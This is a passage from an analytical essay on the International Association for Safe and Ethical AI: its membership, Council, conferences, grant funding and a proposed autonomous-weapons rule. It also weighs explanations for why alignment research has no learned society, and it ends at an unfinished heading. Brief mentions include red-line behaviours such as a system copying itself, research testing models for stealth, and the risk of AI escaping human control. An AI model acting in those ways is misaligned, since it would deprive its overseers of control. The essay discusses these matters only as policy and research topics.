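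Salmon, who had attended, called it an "AI safety conference", although its title also mentioned ethics. He also reported that critics thought the summit had neglected safety in favour of commercial opportunities. Many safety researchers shared that disappointment, according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). In late April, Tegmark organised a conference of experts in Singapore, where he found the mood "exactly the opposite of Paris". The experts' report, published on 8 May, listed the research areas they thought most important for preventing dangers such as loss of human control and easy access to biological weapons.

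## IASEAI as a membership body, 2025 and 2026

IASEAI grew quickly after its first conference. The CDAC Network says the association has more than 2,000 members, plus affiliates. It is much less clear what they can do as members.

### Members and affiliates

IASEAI had 136 affiliates (member organisations) from more than 100 countries, according to Stellar Moments, the third-party summary of Russell's January 2026 webinar. Most of those countries could then have only one affiliate each, so the country count more likely includes countries where individual members live.

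The CDAC Network says the benefit of affiliation is a link to researchers, policymakers and civil society groups with the same goal, and doesn't mention a vote. But it announced its affiliation together with a seat on IASEAI's Council for its executive director, Helen McElhinney. Some affiliates may therefore have much more influence than an ordinary member, but only because their staff were chosen for the Council.

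Organisations can also support IASEAI without adopting all of Stuart Russell's views. Purdue University's partner page, *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, describes the mission as ensuring that AI systems operate safely and ethically, without using the more contentious word "guaranteed".

Neither the CDAC Network nor Stellar Moments mentions a fee for members or affiliates. Among other associations, IAAIL charges nothing and AAAI's regular rate is $135 a year. The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) offered three years of membership for $100 instead of the usual $150. Its members pay $50 less to register for the main conference, so someone who goes every year can save at least as much as the membership costs.

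Organisations usually pay more. The International Association of Applied Psychology charges them $130 to $800 a year, depending on size and membership level, according to its *Affiliate Organization Membership*. Applicants also have to send their constitution or bylaws, and the executive committee decides whether to admit them.

The price of IASEAI membership would matter more if members could vote. When joining is free and takes a minute, a company or campaign group can sign up several hundred supporters just before an election. A fee makes this more expensive, and if members had to wait a year before voting, the group would have to recruit them at least that far ahead.

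### The Council and its four areas

The Council develops IASEAI's policies and gives strategic guidance on community, research, policy and education. McElhinney sits on its Community Committee. The CDAC Network names five other members: Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance. These five are better known for work on AI ethics and policy than for alignment research, although the Research Committee, if there is one, may have members with quite different backgrounds.

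By January 2026 the Council had cut roughly 50 proposals to a list of goals for the year. The community goal was to recruit more members and get them to take part, and the education goal was to improve public understanding of AI risks.

The research goal is the closest to alignment. Russell wants mathematical methods that can guarantee how an AI system will behave, and in particular a formal way to specify what its users want. This is difficult because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks an AI system to cut an office's heating bill doesn't want it to let the pipes freeze, but a specification that covers only the bill would allow that.

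Russell's approach is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that it learns from watching them and defers to their judgement. A system that is sure it should cut the bill has no reason to change course when someone objects, but one that is unsure can treat the objection as evidence that it has misunderstood. Russell stressed at the webinar that he isn't proposing to program a single set of values into every system.

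Policy takes up most of the list:

- People should have a right to know whether they're dealing with a machine or a person.
- Companies shouldn't share people's conversations with AI systems or use them for training.
- There should be limits on lethal autonomous weapons, possibly including a rule for IASEAI's own members.
- Developers should have to prove before release that a system won't cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, giving advice on biological weapons or impersonating people.
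- AI systems shouldn't make children emotionally dependent on them.

The association also wanted to set up regional chapters, gain accreditation with the United Nations and UNESCO, and become a liaison organisation of ISO, the main international body for technical standards. Accreditation and liaison status would give it access to meetings where governments and companies settle the details of rules.

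Someone still has to turn each goal into a text. McElhinney chairs a working group on the right to know, which the CDAC Network describes as knowing when AI systems shape decisions about people. This is broader than knowing whether one is talking to a machine. A refugee could discuss a claim for aid with a human official and never learn that a program had already ranked the claim near the bottom.

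It's also unclear who chose the Council. The CDAC Network announced McElhinney's appointment to the "inaugural Council" without saying who made it. According to Stellar Moments, Russell is president *pro tempore* (for the time being) and Mark Nitzberg is interim executive director. These titles suggest IASEAI plans to choose permanent leaders in some other way. Neither account mentions a past or planned election.

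Temporary leaders aren't unusual in a new association, since someone has to recruit the first voters. But IASEAI was already fourteen months old at the time of the webinar, whereas the Econometric Society had elected leaders from its first day.

### The second conference

IASEAI held its second conference at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, a day longer than the first. Forbes reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The writer also called it the most important AI governance meeting of the year, so was not very neutral, but the attendance figure is plausible for an event of this kind.

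"Researchers" may be a loose description. Werner (2026) announced in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* that the company, which audits AI systems, would take part in a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?". Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* lists the speakers at another session, on AI, human values and social norms. They included Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS, a human rights organisation. Nathan Walker of Rutgers presented an index of AI and human rights. The Jožef Stefan Institute (2026), a Slovenian research centre, described the whole event as focused on global governance and safety standards.

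A researcher could also publish a paper with IASEAI. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference series lists 58 items, about as many papers as the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society accepted in its first year. The first 25 in the series' search results are all dated 15 July 2026, about twenty weeks after the conference. They fill 355 pages, or roughly 14 pages each, so they're full papers and not just abstracts.

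AAAI Press published the proceedings. Papers could have ten pages of content and unlimited references, but no supplementary material. The publisher suggested posting longer versions elsewhere. This is awkward for mathematical work on alignment, where the proofs often fill an appendix, because readers of the published paper would have to look elsewhere for them.

The papers went through peer review, since AAAI Press asked authors to check the details they had given "during the peer-review submission". AAAI Press staff also reviewed the final versions, but only for things like formatting and whether the file displayed properly. The instructions to authors don't cover how many referees read each paper, whether the referees knew who had written it, or how many papers were rejected. A hiring committee would want to know the acceptance rate before deciding how much weight to give a paper in the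 series.

Publishing through AAAI Press is a quick way for a new association to get a respectable publication. IASEAI presumably decides which papers go in, but it doesn't control everything about them. AAAI Press told authors that IASEAI must acquire the copyright, but the first-page notice it asked Microsoft Word users to print names AAAI as the owner. Authors could use an open licence if an employer or funder required one. AAAI also registers the permanent identifiers that let search engines and other researchers find the papers.

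Some alignment researchers have published in the series. Rohin Shah, who doubted that reviewers could fix confused posts on the Alignment Forum, wrote a paper with eight co-authors on testing advanced models for stealth and situational awareness.

Forbes and Werner both call the IASEAI conference annual. IASEAI held it in February 2025 and February 2026, but it isn't clear whether there will be a third in 2027.

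### Who pays for it

On 17 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a second grant to IASEAI, for $1.95 million. The first, in February 2025, was for $1.85 million. Both were for general support. The institute lists the amounts as "recommended", so the payments may have differed. If the first grant had to last until the second, IASEAI could have spent about $106,000 a month.

Members' dues would bring in far less. The table shows what IASEAI might raise from its members, affiliates and conference, using other associations' prices or round numbers where its own figures are unknown.

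| Source | Assumption | Income | Share of the $1.95 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | 2,000 members at $100 | $200,000 | 10% |
| Dues at AAAI's rate | 2,000 members at $135 | $270,000 | 14% |
| Affiliates' fees | 136 affiliates at the psychologists' top rate of $800 | $108,800 | 6% |
| Conference fees | 800 people at $300 | $240,000 | 12% |

Even with dues at AAAI's rate, the three kinds of income would total about $619,000, less than a third of the grant, and much of the conference income would go toward paying for the conference itself. To replace the grant with dues alone, IASEAI would need 19,500 members paying $100 each, or $975 from each of its current members.

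The comparison understates dues a little, because members pay every year and the grant may have to last longer than a year. If the second grant also covers seventeen and a half months, it's worth about $1.34 million a year, and dues of $200,000 would be 15% of that. IASEAI would still have to shrink a great deal to operate on dues alone.

IASEAI might be able to survive on dues, because according to Stellar Moments it runs "entirely on volunteers". That is hard to reconcile with its $1.85 million unless most of the money goes on costs such as venues, travel and contractors, or IASEAI is saving it to hire people later. The summary may also have applied a remark about the Council and its committees to the whole association. Without paid staff, IASEAI would struggle to hold a three-day conference for 800 people and lobby for five policies at once.

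IASEAI refuses gifts from companies, according to Stellar Moments. This protects it from the suspicion that it is influenced by the companies it wants to regulate, which could most easily afford to fund it. However, the CDAC Network says some affiliates come from industry, and any fee they pay could arguably count as a gift. Companies also pay the salaries of some Council members. Rossi's work for the Community Committee costs IASEAI nothing, but IBM may be contributing some of her working time.

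IASEAI may have donors other than the Future of Life Institute, which made the two grants. But if the institute provides most of IASEAI's money, the association would have to cut back sharply or find another funder when the grants stopped. Its leaders would know this whenever they considered opposing something the institute wanted, even if nobody at the institute mentioned it. Critics can also easily question IASEAI's independence, because the institute campaigns on AI policy and its president, Max Tegmark, sat on the committee that set up IASEAI.

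None of this means that the institute decides what IASEAI says. General support leaves a recipient more freedom than other grants because it isn't tied to a particular project. Alfred Cowles had little influence over what *Econometrica* printed, although econometricians had an elected council that could have turned him down. A better test of IASEAI's independence would be whether the institute gave it another grant after the two had disagreed in public.

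### A rule against work on autonomous weapons

The Council's goal on weapons could change what membership means. One possibility raised at the webinar was a binding principle for members, like the American Medical Association's ban on doctors taking part in executions.

Such a rule could help people who already want to refuse. When a prison asks a doctor to assist, the doctor can point to the profession's ethics, which is easier than defending a personal objection to an employer. An engineer at a drone company could do the same. If enough engineers belonged to the association, the company might have trouble finding others to do the work.

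The comparison fails on what counts as taking part. An execution happens at a known time with few people in the room, and it's fairly easy to describe what a doctor would do there. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to a weapon over several years, and some never learn that they did. Suppose one engineer writes a program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs for a traffic survey, and an arms company later buys it. A second writes code that lets a drone keep following a vehicle after it loses contact with its operator. A third trains the drone to choose which vehicles to attack. The rule would clearly cover the third engineer and probably not the first. The second is harder to judge, because a rescue service could use the same code to follow a drifting boat.

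IASEAI would also need its members' consent to the rule. More than 2,000 people had joined by the time of the CDAC Network's announcement, presumably without promising anything about weapons. The association could ask them to accept the rule when they renewed, and lose those who refused. Or it could hold a vote, which would give the rule more authority over the members who voted against it. If the Council imposed the rule itself, people whom the members may never have chosen would be deciding which jobs members could take.

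Someone would then have to investigate. Military work is often secret, so a complaint would probably come from a colleague, who might break the law by handing over the evidence. IASEAI can't force a company to produce documents. It would need people to hear both sides, different people to hear an appeal, and a lawyer in case the accused member sued. One contested case could easily use up a large part of a year's dues.

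AAAI's procedure for expelling members would be a reasonable model, but expulsion from IASEAI would do an engineer as little harm as expulsion from AAAI. The American Medical Association doesn't license doctors either, but state medical boards do, and a doctor has to worry about how a board might judge a serious breach of ethics. Engineers who build autonomous weapons could leave IASEAI or never join, so the rule would mostly bind people who already agreed with it.

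The rule could still be useful as a public commitment, but only if the association enforces it at least once when doing so is inconvenient. A government that heard IASEAI argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons would then know that its members had accepted the same limit.

### IASEAI on the seven functions

IASEAI does well on collective voice, since it has issued demands in its own name and has a Council whose job is to develop policy. But it can be hard to tell the association's positions from its president's. At the webinar, Russell argued most strongly for making AI companies legally liable for harm. They would then need insurance, he said, and insurers would require safer practices before selling it. American insurers, for example, set up a laboratory to test products because early electrical wiring caused so many fires.

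Russell also wanted computer chips to check a program before running it. The developer would supply a proof that the program was safe and the chip would verify it, so no central authority would have to approve the program. Nobody can yet write such a proof for a large language model. Stellar Moments' summary doesn't list liability or chips among the Council's goals, but a listener could easily have taken both for IASEAI policy.

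| Function | Does IASEAI have it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Partly | It has more than 2,000 members, but their rights are unclear |
| Elected government | No sign of it | The CDAC Network describes a Council member as appointed, and the president's title is temporary |
| Regular meeting | Yes | It held its own conference in February 2025 and February 2026 |
| Reviewed publication | Yes | Its proceedings contain peer-reviewed papers, though AAAI Press produces them |
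| Recognition of work | Unclear | Its activities include awards, but it's uncertain whether researchers choose the winners |
| Rules of conduct | Not yet | The rule on autonomous weapons is only a possibility |
| Collective voice | Mostly | It takes positions in its own name, but members' part in them is unclear |

An election would be the easiest way to improve this score. The International Society for Industrial Ecology (ISIE), whose members study how materials and energy move through economies, has about half as many members as IASEAI. In its 2026 election, 213 members, or 21%, voted to fill two board seats and two seats on the nominations committee (ISIE, 2026). At the same turnout, about 420 people would vote in an IASEAI election. That would be a small share of the membership, but it would give Russell or his successor a much better claim to speak for the rest.

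## Why alignment has had no society of its own

Alignment researchers don't appear to have an association for their own field, although people who worry about AI will evidently join one, since IASEAI has attracted more than 2,000 members. There may be too few alignment researchers, or they may disagree too much about what good research is. Forums and machine-learning conferences may already give them enough places to publish and meet, and donors may pay for what dues would otherwise buy. Many researchers work for competing companies, and some may think advanced AI will arrive too soon for a new institution to matter.

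A good explanation should fit alignment's history and involve an obstacle that the founders of the five older societies didn't overcome. This test can weaken an explanation but can't prove one.

### How many people work on AI safety

A field with a few dozen researchers may not need a society, because they can all know each other. Elections, a journal and a complaints procedure would also take up a lot of their time. If size was the obstacle, we would expect alignment researchers to have founded a society once there were about as many of them as there were econometricians in 1930, when the Econometric Society began.

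The latest count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time jobs count as one), up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

McAleese listed all the organisations he could find, including 67 active ones that do technical work. He estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, and calls the result an "intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 he had listed. Another noticed that he had raised his figures for past years and suspected that the current count was 50% to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that the past figures rose partly because his new model gives each organisation its present staff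 for every year since it was founded. That inflates the early years but doesn't affect 2025.

The count covers all of AI safety, so it includes people who don't work on alignment. It also leaves out many people who work on safety only some of the time, who could also join a society. At the 21% annual growth McAleese found, the technical side would have reached about 730 people by late 2026.

Sixteen people founded the Econometric Society, and a year later it had 163 charter members. One of McAleese's readers recalls that at most 30 people were doing alignment research in 2015, so the field may well have been too small for a society then. By 2022, McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers, nearly twice the number of charter members. Unless his count is far too high, small size doesn't explain why there is no society today.

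### Olson's theory of shared goods

The economist Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains why people with a common interest often fail to organise, even when they would all gain from it. Suppose 600 researchers would each get $300 of benefit a year from a society that costs $60,000 a year to run. Annual dues of $100 each would cover the cost and leave everyone $200 better off. But one person's dues pay for only 1/600 of the society, which is worth about 50 cents to that person. If everyone in the field benefits whether or not they join, each researcher does better by letting the others pay.

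Associations can get around this by offering benefits that only members receive, such as a discount on conference registration. Olson calls these selective incentives. In *The Logic of Collective Action* he also developed a "by-product" theory of large lobbying groups, in which members join for some private benefit and the group spends part of what they pay on lobbying.

Research on professional associations supports some of this. *Professional Associations and the Free Rider Problem* examined state associations of optometrists in the United States and found that smaller groups had less free riding and that selective incentives helped associations recruit members. If the same is true of alignment researchers, they should have found it easier to organise when there were fewer of them, which is another problem for the explanation that the field was too small.

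Other evidence counts against Olson. *Incentives in Collective Action Organizations* found that members who cared about an organisation's values and social life gave more time and money. Material benefits had no such effect, or attracted people who didn't want to take part. *Engagement Motivations in Professional Associations* (2014) surveyed members of three engineering and two health care associations, and found some evidence that public benefits, such as lobbying for the profession, motivated them. But both studies looked at people who had already joined, so they are less relevant to founding a society than the optometry study, which looked at why people join.

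Many alignment researchers chose the field to prevent a disaster, so they may be more willing than optometrists to pay for something everyone shares. But they may reasonably think that mentoring a newcomer or publishing a result does more good than paying dues.

### Forums as a substitute

The most common reasons for joining a society are things alignment researchers can get elsewhere. For *Why Do Scientists Join Societies?*, Grimwade surveyed 340 readers of *The Scientist*, 82.4% of whom belonged to at least one society. Important reasons for joining included meetings (67.4%), contact with other scientists (65.6%) and journals (60.1%). Alignment researchers can meet at invitation-only workshops, and can publish and argue for free on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

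The Alignment Forum's founders deliberately chose to build a website instead of running a conference or a journal, as a learned society usually would. This is evidence that forums took the place of a society. None of the other explanations has such direct support from people who were making the decision at the time.

A society could provide the elections, enforceable rules of conduct and collective voice that forums lack, but few people pay dues mainly to vote for a council. Econometricians and risk analysts wanted journals, and joining the societies that published them also let them elect officers. This extends Olson's by-product theory from lobbying to elections. Alignment researchers could publish without becoming members of anything, so they had no membership through which to demand a vote. This argument is inferred from two societies, but it explains which functions are missing better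 than the other explanations do.

Forums have also caused problems. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues found in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) that researchers shared ideas across different media to exchange information faster, which made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. The Alignment Journal's founders later decided that forum comments couldn't replace expert review, but they started a journal without members rather than a society.

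### A home in machine learning

An alignment researcher who trains language models can present the results at a machine-learning conference, where other people who train language models will understand them. A separate society would charge this researcher another fee and perhaps offer a smaller audience. If this explains why alignment has had no society, the researchers who fit in worst at machine-learning conferences should be the first to build their own venues.

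Alignment's dedicated venues have mostly focused on theory. The Alignment Forum grew out of a site for agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, and the Alignment Journal now favours theory over new training methods. In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks most of the field works on the wrong problems, called for more dedicated venues in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He wanted physicists to form a community mostly separate from other alignment researchers, and cited the theory conference ILIAD as a small example.

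Theorists have become a much smaller part of the field. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The early shares may be unreliable, because some years had fewer than 50 papers. The theorists' share could also have fallen because other researchers wrote far more papers, even if conferences didn't turn theorists away. Still, the researchers with the best reason to want their own society may be too few to run one. McAleese lists three active organisations under agent foundations, with eight full-time equivalent staff between them, although other theorists work elsewhere.

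Ethicists also relied on existing societies, which sponsor their two main conferences. *Whose Safety?* found that the choice of venue affects which subjects get published. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, are about privacy. The ethicists' own conferences also cover governance, participation and accountability, which NeurIPS and ICML rarely do. If alignment researchers depend on a larger field, some of their subjects may likewise rarely get published.

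Researchers in AI and law set up their own association even though much larger societies already existed for AI and for law. So belonging to a larger field doesn't prevent people from founding a society, though it probably makes doing so less urgent for most of them.

### Donors instead of dues

Donor funding can remove the need for dues, which are one of the main reasons to recruit members. If half of the 600 technical researchers paid $100 a year, a society would collect $30,000. The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers an average of about $3,000 per paper, so that sum would cover about ten papers. IASEAI's second grant alone was $1.95 million, 65 times as much as those dues.

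Olson expected something like this. He thought a group's common interests typically lead to the "exploitation of the great by the small", in which whoever has most to gain pays for nearly everything and the rest benefit for free. Many of the donors have a more generous motive, which is to make AI safer for everybody. *An Alignment Journal* calls peer review a "crucial public good", and the Alignment Journal's organisers pay for it with grants instead of subscriptions.

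Alignment's nonprofits had donors from early on, and their boards never had to ask members for money. IASEAI also had a large grant before its first conference. If this funding is why alignment has had no society of its own, other fields with rich patrons should also have few societies with elected leaders. The Econometric Society is an exception, but it had an elected council before Alfred Cowles offered to pay for its journal.

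Whether a society has voting members before it finds a donor may matter more than how much the donor gives. Staff who already have funding have little reason to give anyone else a vote, but members who can already vote are able to negotiate with a donor. This is a guess based on one old society and a few young nonprofits. It also explains only part of why alignment has no society, because donors would probably have funded one if respected alignment researchers had asked. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funded IASEAI.

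### No agreed methods or definition

Alignment researchers disagree about what the field is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that safety and ethics researchers give the word "alignment" different meanings. Even people who mean roughly the same thing can disagree about the aim. Wentworth treats alignment as one big problem, but a reviewer of his essay preferred to see it as a field for developing deep scientific understanding. The founders of a society would have to decide whom to admit and what to reward, and they could spend years arguing about both.

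There isn't much agreement on evidence either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that checked ten papers for practices it considers important. One practice seems to have been absent from all ten, but with a sample that small, more than a quarter of all alignment papers could still use it. Only one person coded the papers. The more useful finding is that practices differed between groups. Worst-case testing of models was concentrated in a few groups and didn't appear in the papers on interpretability or on training from human feedback.

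Disagreement about methods and membership is a poor explanation for why alignment has no society. Econometricians, risk analysts and conservation biologists all founded societies before they shared a method. The econometricians also disagreed about whom to admit, but started anyway by creating two classes of member. Such disagreement could better explain why alignment has no prizes or standard curriculum, since a committee has to choose between different kinds of work to set up either one.

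Of the four societies, only the cryptologists' clearly fits the reading of Kuhn in which a society is a sign of agreement. The other three formed while researchers were still divided. This favours the reading in which societies help produce agreement, although there is little sign that these three did.

A shared subject or purpose seems to be enough to start a society, which may then do many useful things without producing a paradigm. This conclusion rests on only four societies, because it isn't clear how much the AI and law researchers agreed on. If it's right, the lack of an alignment society is very weak evidence of how mature the research is.

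Wentworth had hoped alignment would acquire a paradigm and progress much faster, but by late 2024 he called that hope "basically dead". He thought some agreement had formed around problems that were easy to make progress on. A critic replied that working on tractable problems is often sensible, and that Wentworth was mainly complaining about other researchers' taste. Neither treated the lack of a society as the cause.

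### Work inside competing companies

Employees of rival AI companies may be unable to discuss their best work, and their employers may not want them to join an organisation that could criticise the industry. How much this matters depends partly on how many alignment researchers the companies employ.

McAleese lists 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, or about 15% of his total. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Its count included security staff, temporary fellows and people with vague job titles, and came to 119 people at Anthropic, where McAleese listed 40. Three of the companies said the estimates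 were too low but didn't provide their own.

Using Glass.ai's figures in McAleese's count would raise the companies' share to about 42%. This estimate is very rough because it mixes two definitions of safety work, but even then most of the researchers would work outside those companies.

Safety researchers at companies also publish a good deal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for joint papers between institutions. Companies accounted for 255 papers on safety and reliability, and universities for 438. The companies' share of safety papers in the dataset was therefore 37%, compared with 29% of all papers on generative AI. Companies published relatively little on policy and on risks after a system's release, so their researchers may be freer to write about how to train a model than about the harm it does in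 use.

Cryptology is the best historical test of whether secrecy prevents a field from forming a learned society. Most of the planning committee for the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) worked for companies or the government, and the NSA had recently tried to restrict publication. The cryptologists could still found a society because meetings and a journal require only the work that people are free to share.

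An alignment society would find it much harder to take collective positions than to publish and hold meetings. If it voted to ask governments to limit the training of new models, a member who worked at OpenAI might have to campaign against their employer's plans or explain their vote to a manager. Employment at AI companies may therefore explain why researchers haven't organized to take strong positions together, but it is a weak explanation for why they have no society that mainly publishes and holds meetings.

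### Too little time

Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years may not want to spend two of them setting up a society. The econometricians and conservation biologists each took about two years to go from founding a society to publishing a journal. In that time, a researcher could run several training programmes or finish a research project.

This belief does not fully explain the lack of a society, because researchers in a hurry still build institutions. Conservation biologists were in a hurry too, and they founded a society. Alignment researchers have built workshops, a forum, mentoring programmes and now a journal. Their first nonprofit began in 2000, and a society founded then would have had 25 years to prove useful.

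Urgency may have influenced what they built. The Alignment Forum let authors publish immediately, and Kirchner and colleagues describe a field that put speed first. People in a hurry may prefer a website they can launch in a few months to a constitution they have to negotiate. This is plausible, but people who aren't in a hurry also like quick answers, so a preference for speed is weak evidence about anyone's forecasts.

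### What the founders were complaining about

Most of these explanations concern what alignment lacked. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) instead gives four conditions that help people change a field when their colleagues resist. A movement is more likely to start when high-status people complain about the main ideas in their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, places to meet possible recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to people already in the field.

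MIRI took an early interest in this theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview for MIRI's blog, Frickel said that new ideas win because their supporters build networks and alliances, and that good data isn't enough. In Muehlhauser's summary, the four conditions were only a starting point, because the sociologists hadn't studied movements comprehensively.

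Alignment researchers now meet all four conditions at least partly. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the most eminent AI researchers. Donors provide money, and companies and nonprofits provide jobs. Alignment researchers have laboratories, conferences and research retreats, which are among the theory's examples of recruiting places. Many people outside the field also share their concerns. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

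The theory correctly suggests that alignment would grow, but it doesn't explain why growth produced nonprofits instead of a learned society. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) makes the related criticism that the theory lists helpful conditions without tracing how particular institutions and networks brought about a change.

Differences in what researchers complained about may help explain why alignment has no society of its own. Ragnar Frisch and Robert Cumming both wanted somewhere to publish, and a society with a journal was an obvious answer. Bengio and Russell can publish wherever they like. They complain that companies are building systems nobody knows how to control, and an alignment journal would do little about that. IASEAI addresses their complaint better because it lobbies governments. Less famous researchers, such as the PhD student who couldn't get into the Alignment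 Forum, had complaints closer to Frisch's but much less power to start a society.

This last explanation is an inference from a few founders, but it also helps explain why the field's best-known people put their effort into a broader association.

### How the explanations rank

The table puts the seven explanations in order, starting with the one that survives best.

| Explanation | What it explains | Main evidence against it | Basis for the judgement |
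|---|---|---|---|
| Online forums | Why researchers could publish without members or dues | Some later wanted a journal too | The forum's founders gave this reason themselves |
| Machine-learning conferences | Why most experimental researchers feel little need for a society | AI and law researchers had larger societies and still founded their own | Inference, with some data on publications |
| Philanthropic funding | Why alignment bodies have boards and not voters | The Econometric Society had both a patron and a council | Inference from very few cases |
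| No agreed methods or definition | Why prizes and a curriculum are difficult | Three societies began without a common method | Inference from four cases |
| Work inside companies | Why a collective voice is difficult | Company employees helped to found IACR | Inference from one close case |
| Too little time | Perhaps a preference for quick projects | Conservation biologists were in a hurry too | Inference from one close case |
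| Small size | The years before about 2018 | Alignment has outgrown the early Econometric Society | A rough headcount, but a wide margin |

The first three explanations work better together than separately, and they show how alignment could have ended up without a society even if nobody decided against one. Most researchers could get what they wanted from forums and conferences, and donors paid for much of the rest. The theorists had more reason to want something of their own, but there were few of them, and they could get a grant for a journal without recruiting members.

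### The case against having a society

Some people would say that alignment is better off without a society. Steven Wiley, in *To Join or Not to Join*, argues that the benefits of joining scientific societies shrink every year. Membership used to bring cheap journals, for example, but now he wonders each year whether to renew. A new field could skip an institution that older fields keep mainly out of habit.

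The simplest objection to a society is the time and money it would take. Somebody would have to run elections, answer emails and hear complaints, and experienced alignment researchers could spend that time on research or on mentoring newcomers. Members would also have to pay. A 2014 survey by the publisher John Wiley & Sons, summarised in Associations Now's *Data Nugget* (2015), found that high cost was the most common reason people gave for not joining a scholarly society, at 24%. But 15% said nobody had ever invited them and 12% said it had never occurred to them to join, so some would presumably have joined if asked. IAAIL also shows that a society can charge nothing and do very little. The objection is convincing against a society with a large staff and conference, but much less so against a small one.

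A bigger danger is that people who already have power would take over the society. Large companies could encourage their staff to join and vote. If Glass.ai's estimate is about right, these companies' employees might make up two-fifths of the technical membership. Wentworth's essay suggests another way this could happen. He imagines one newcomer who tries a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves the field. Another picks an easier problem, gets results and keeps his funding. If this happens often, people working on easier problems will become the majority, and in a society they could elect each other and give each other prizes.

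Elections could increase the influence of companies and donors, who already have a great deal. Companies decide what their own teams study, and a few donors choose which outside researchers get paid. A society could at least publish its members' employers, limit how many council seats one company's staff can hold and let dissatisfied members stand for office. Theorists might still lose every vote, which would leave them in much the same position as today, except that the majority could claim to speak for them. That could make it harder for theorists to get people outside the society to listen to them.

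A society might also set standards too early. Suppose it had made worst-case testing a condition for its prizes. Researchers who attack models to find their weaknesses would have had an advantage, because they already run such tests. An interpretability researcher with excellent work might have added a pointless test or given up on the prize. Once students learn to write papers that win prizes, a bad standard can be hard to remove.

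This is probably the best argument against a society that gives prizes or certifies good work, but it applies much less to one that mainly holds meetings and elects representatives. The Society for Risk Analysis has operated without a shared method since 1980. Alignment researchers would also face standards without a society, because conference referees and grantmakers apply their own when they reject papers and proposals.

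## Whether joining safety with ethics helps alignment or blurs it

IASEAI's founders put safety and ethics in one association while people in the two fields were arguing in public. An alignment researcher who joins shares a conference, a Council and a public voice with ethicists, some of whom think alignment already gets too much money and attention. This could give alignment researchers useful allies, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to tell what alignment is.

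### How the two communities came to quarrel

The quarrel became hard to ignore in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many who worked on AI's existing effects on society criticised it. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, an essay published later that year, lists each side's complaints about the other. It withholds some references and thanks nobody by name, citing the sensitivity of the subject.

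Many of the complaints were about priorities. *Whose Safety?* quotes two interviews from 2023. Max Tegmark, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton considered bias and discrimination less serious threats than the possibility that digital intelligence would replace people. The linguist Emily Bender explained such views by writing that AI was unlikely to hurt elites until it had hurt everybody else.

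People on the alignment side thought their critics were avoiding the argument. The essay cites the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that ethicists dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound reasons. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, called the claim that one problem distracts from another "a thinly-disguised fight over group status / politics". Alignment researchers also resented the charge that their concerns were rooted in racism or eugenics. *Whose Safety?* made a similar charge as recently as 2026, drawing on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres.

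Money worsened relations between ethicists and alignment researchers. Ethicists who had spent their careers on the harms of algorithms struggled to find funding. Companies had fired some of them for raising those harms, and often the same companies now spent heavily on alignment. Some alignment researchers disputed that there was a funding imbalance.

Even the names of the fields caused offence. Using "safety" to mean only preventing extinction implies that discrimination doesn't endanger anyone. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem makes the people who work on it sound short-sighted, although the problem will probably last for decades. "Ethics" is misleading too, because some of the best-known moral philosophers who study AI are mainly worried about the distant future.

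According to the essay, the main disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will want to spend heavily on preventing it, while someone who puts it at one in a million will see that spending as money taken from people whom AI already harms. The two sides can't settle the argument about money until they have discussed the probability, and that discussion has gone badly. When alignment researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk, the ethicists felt interrogated.

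### What blurring would look like

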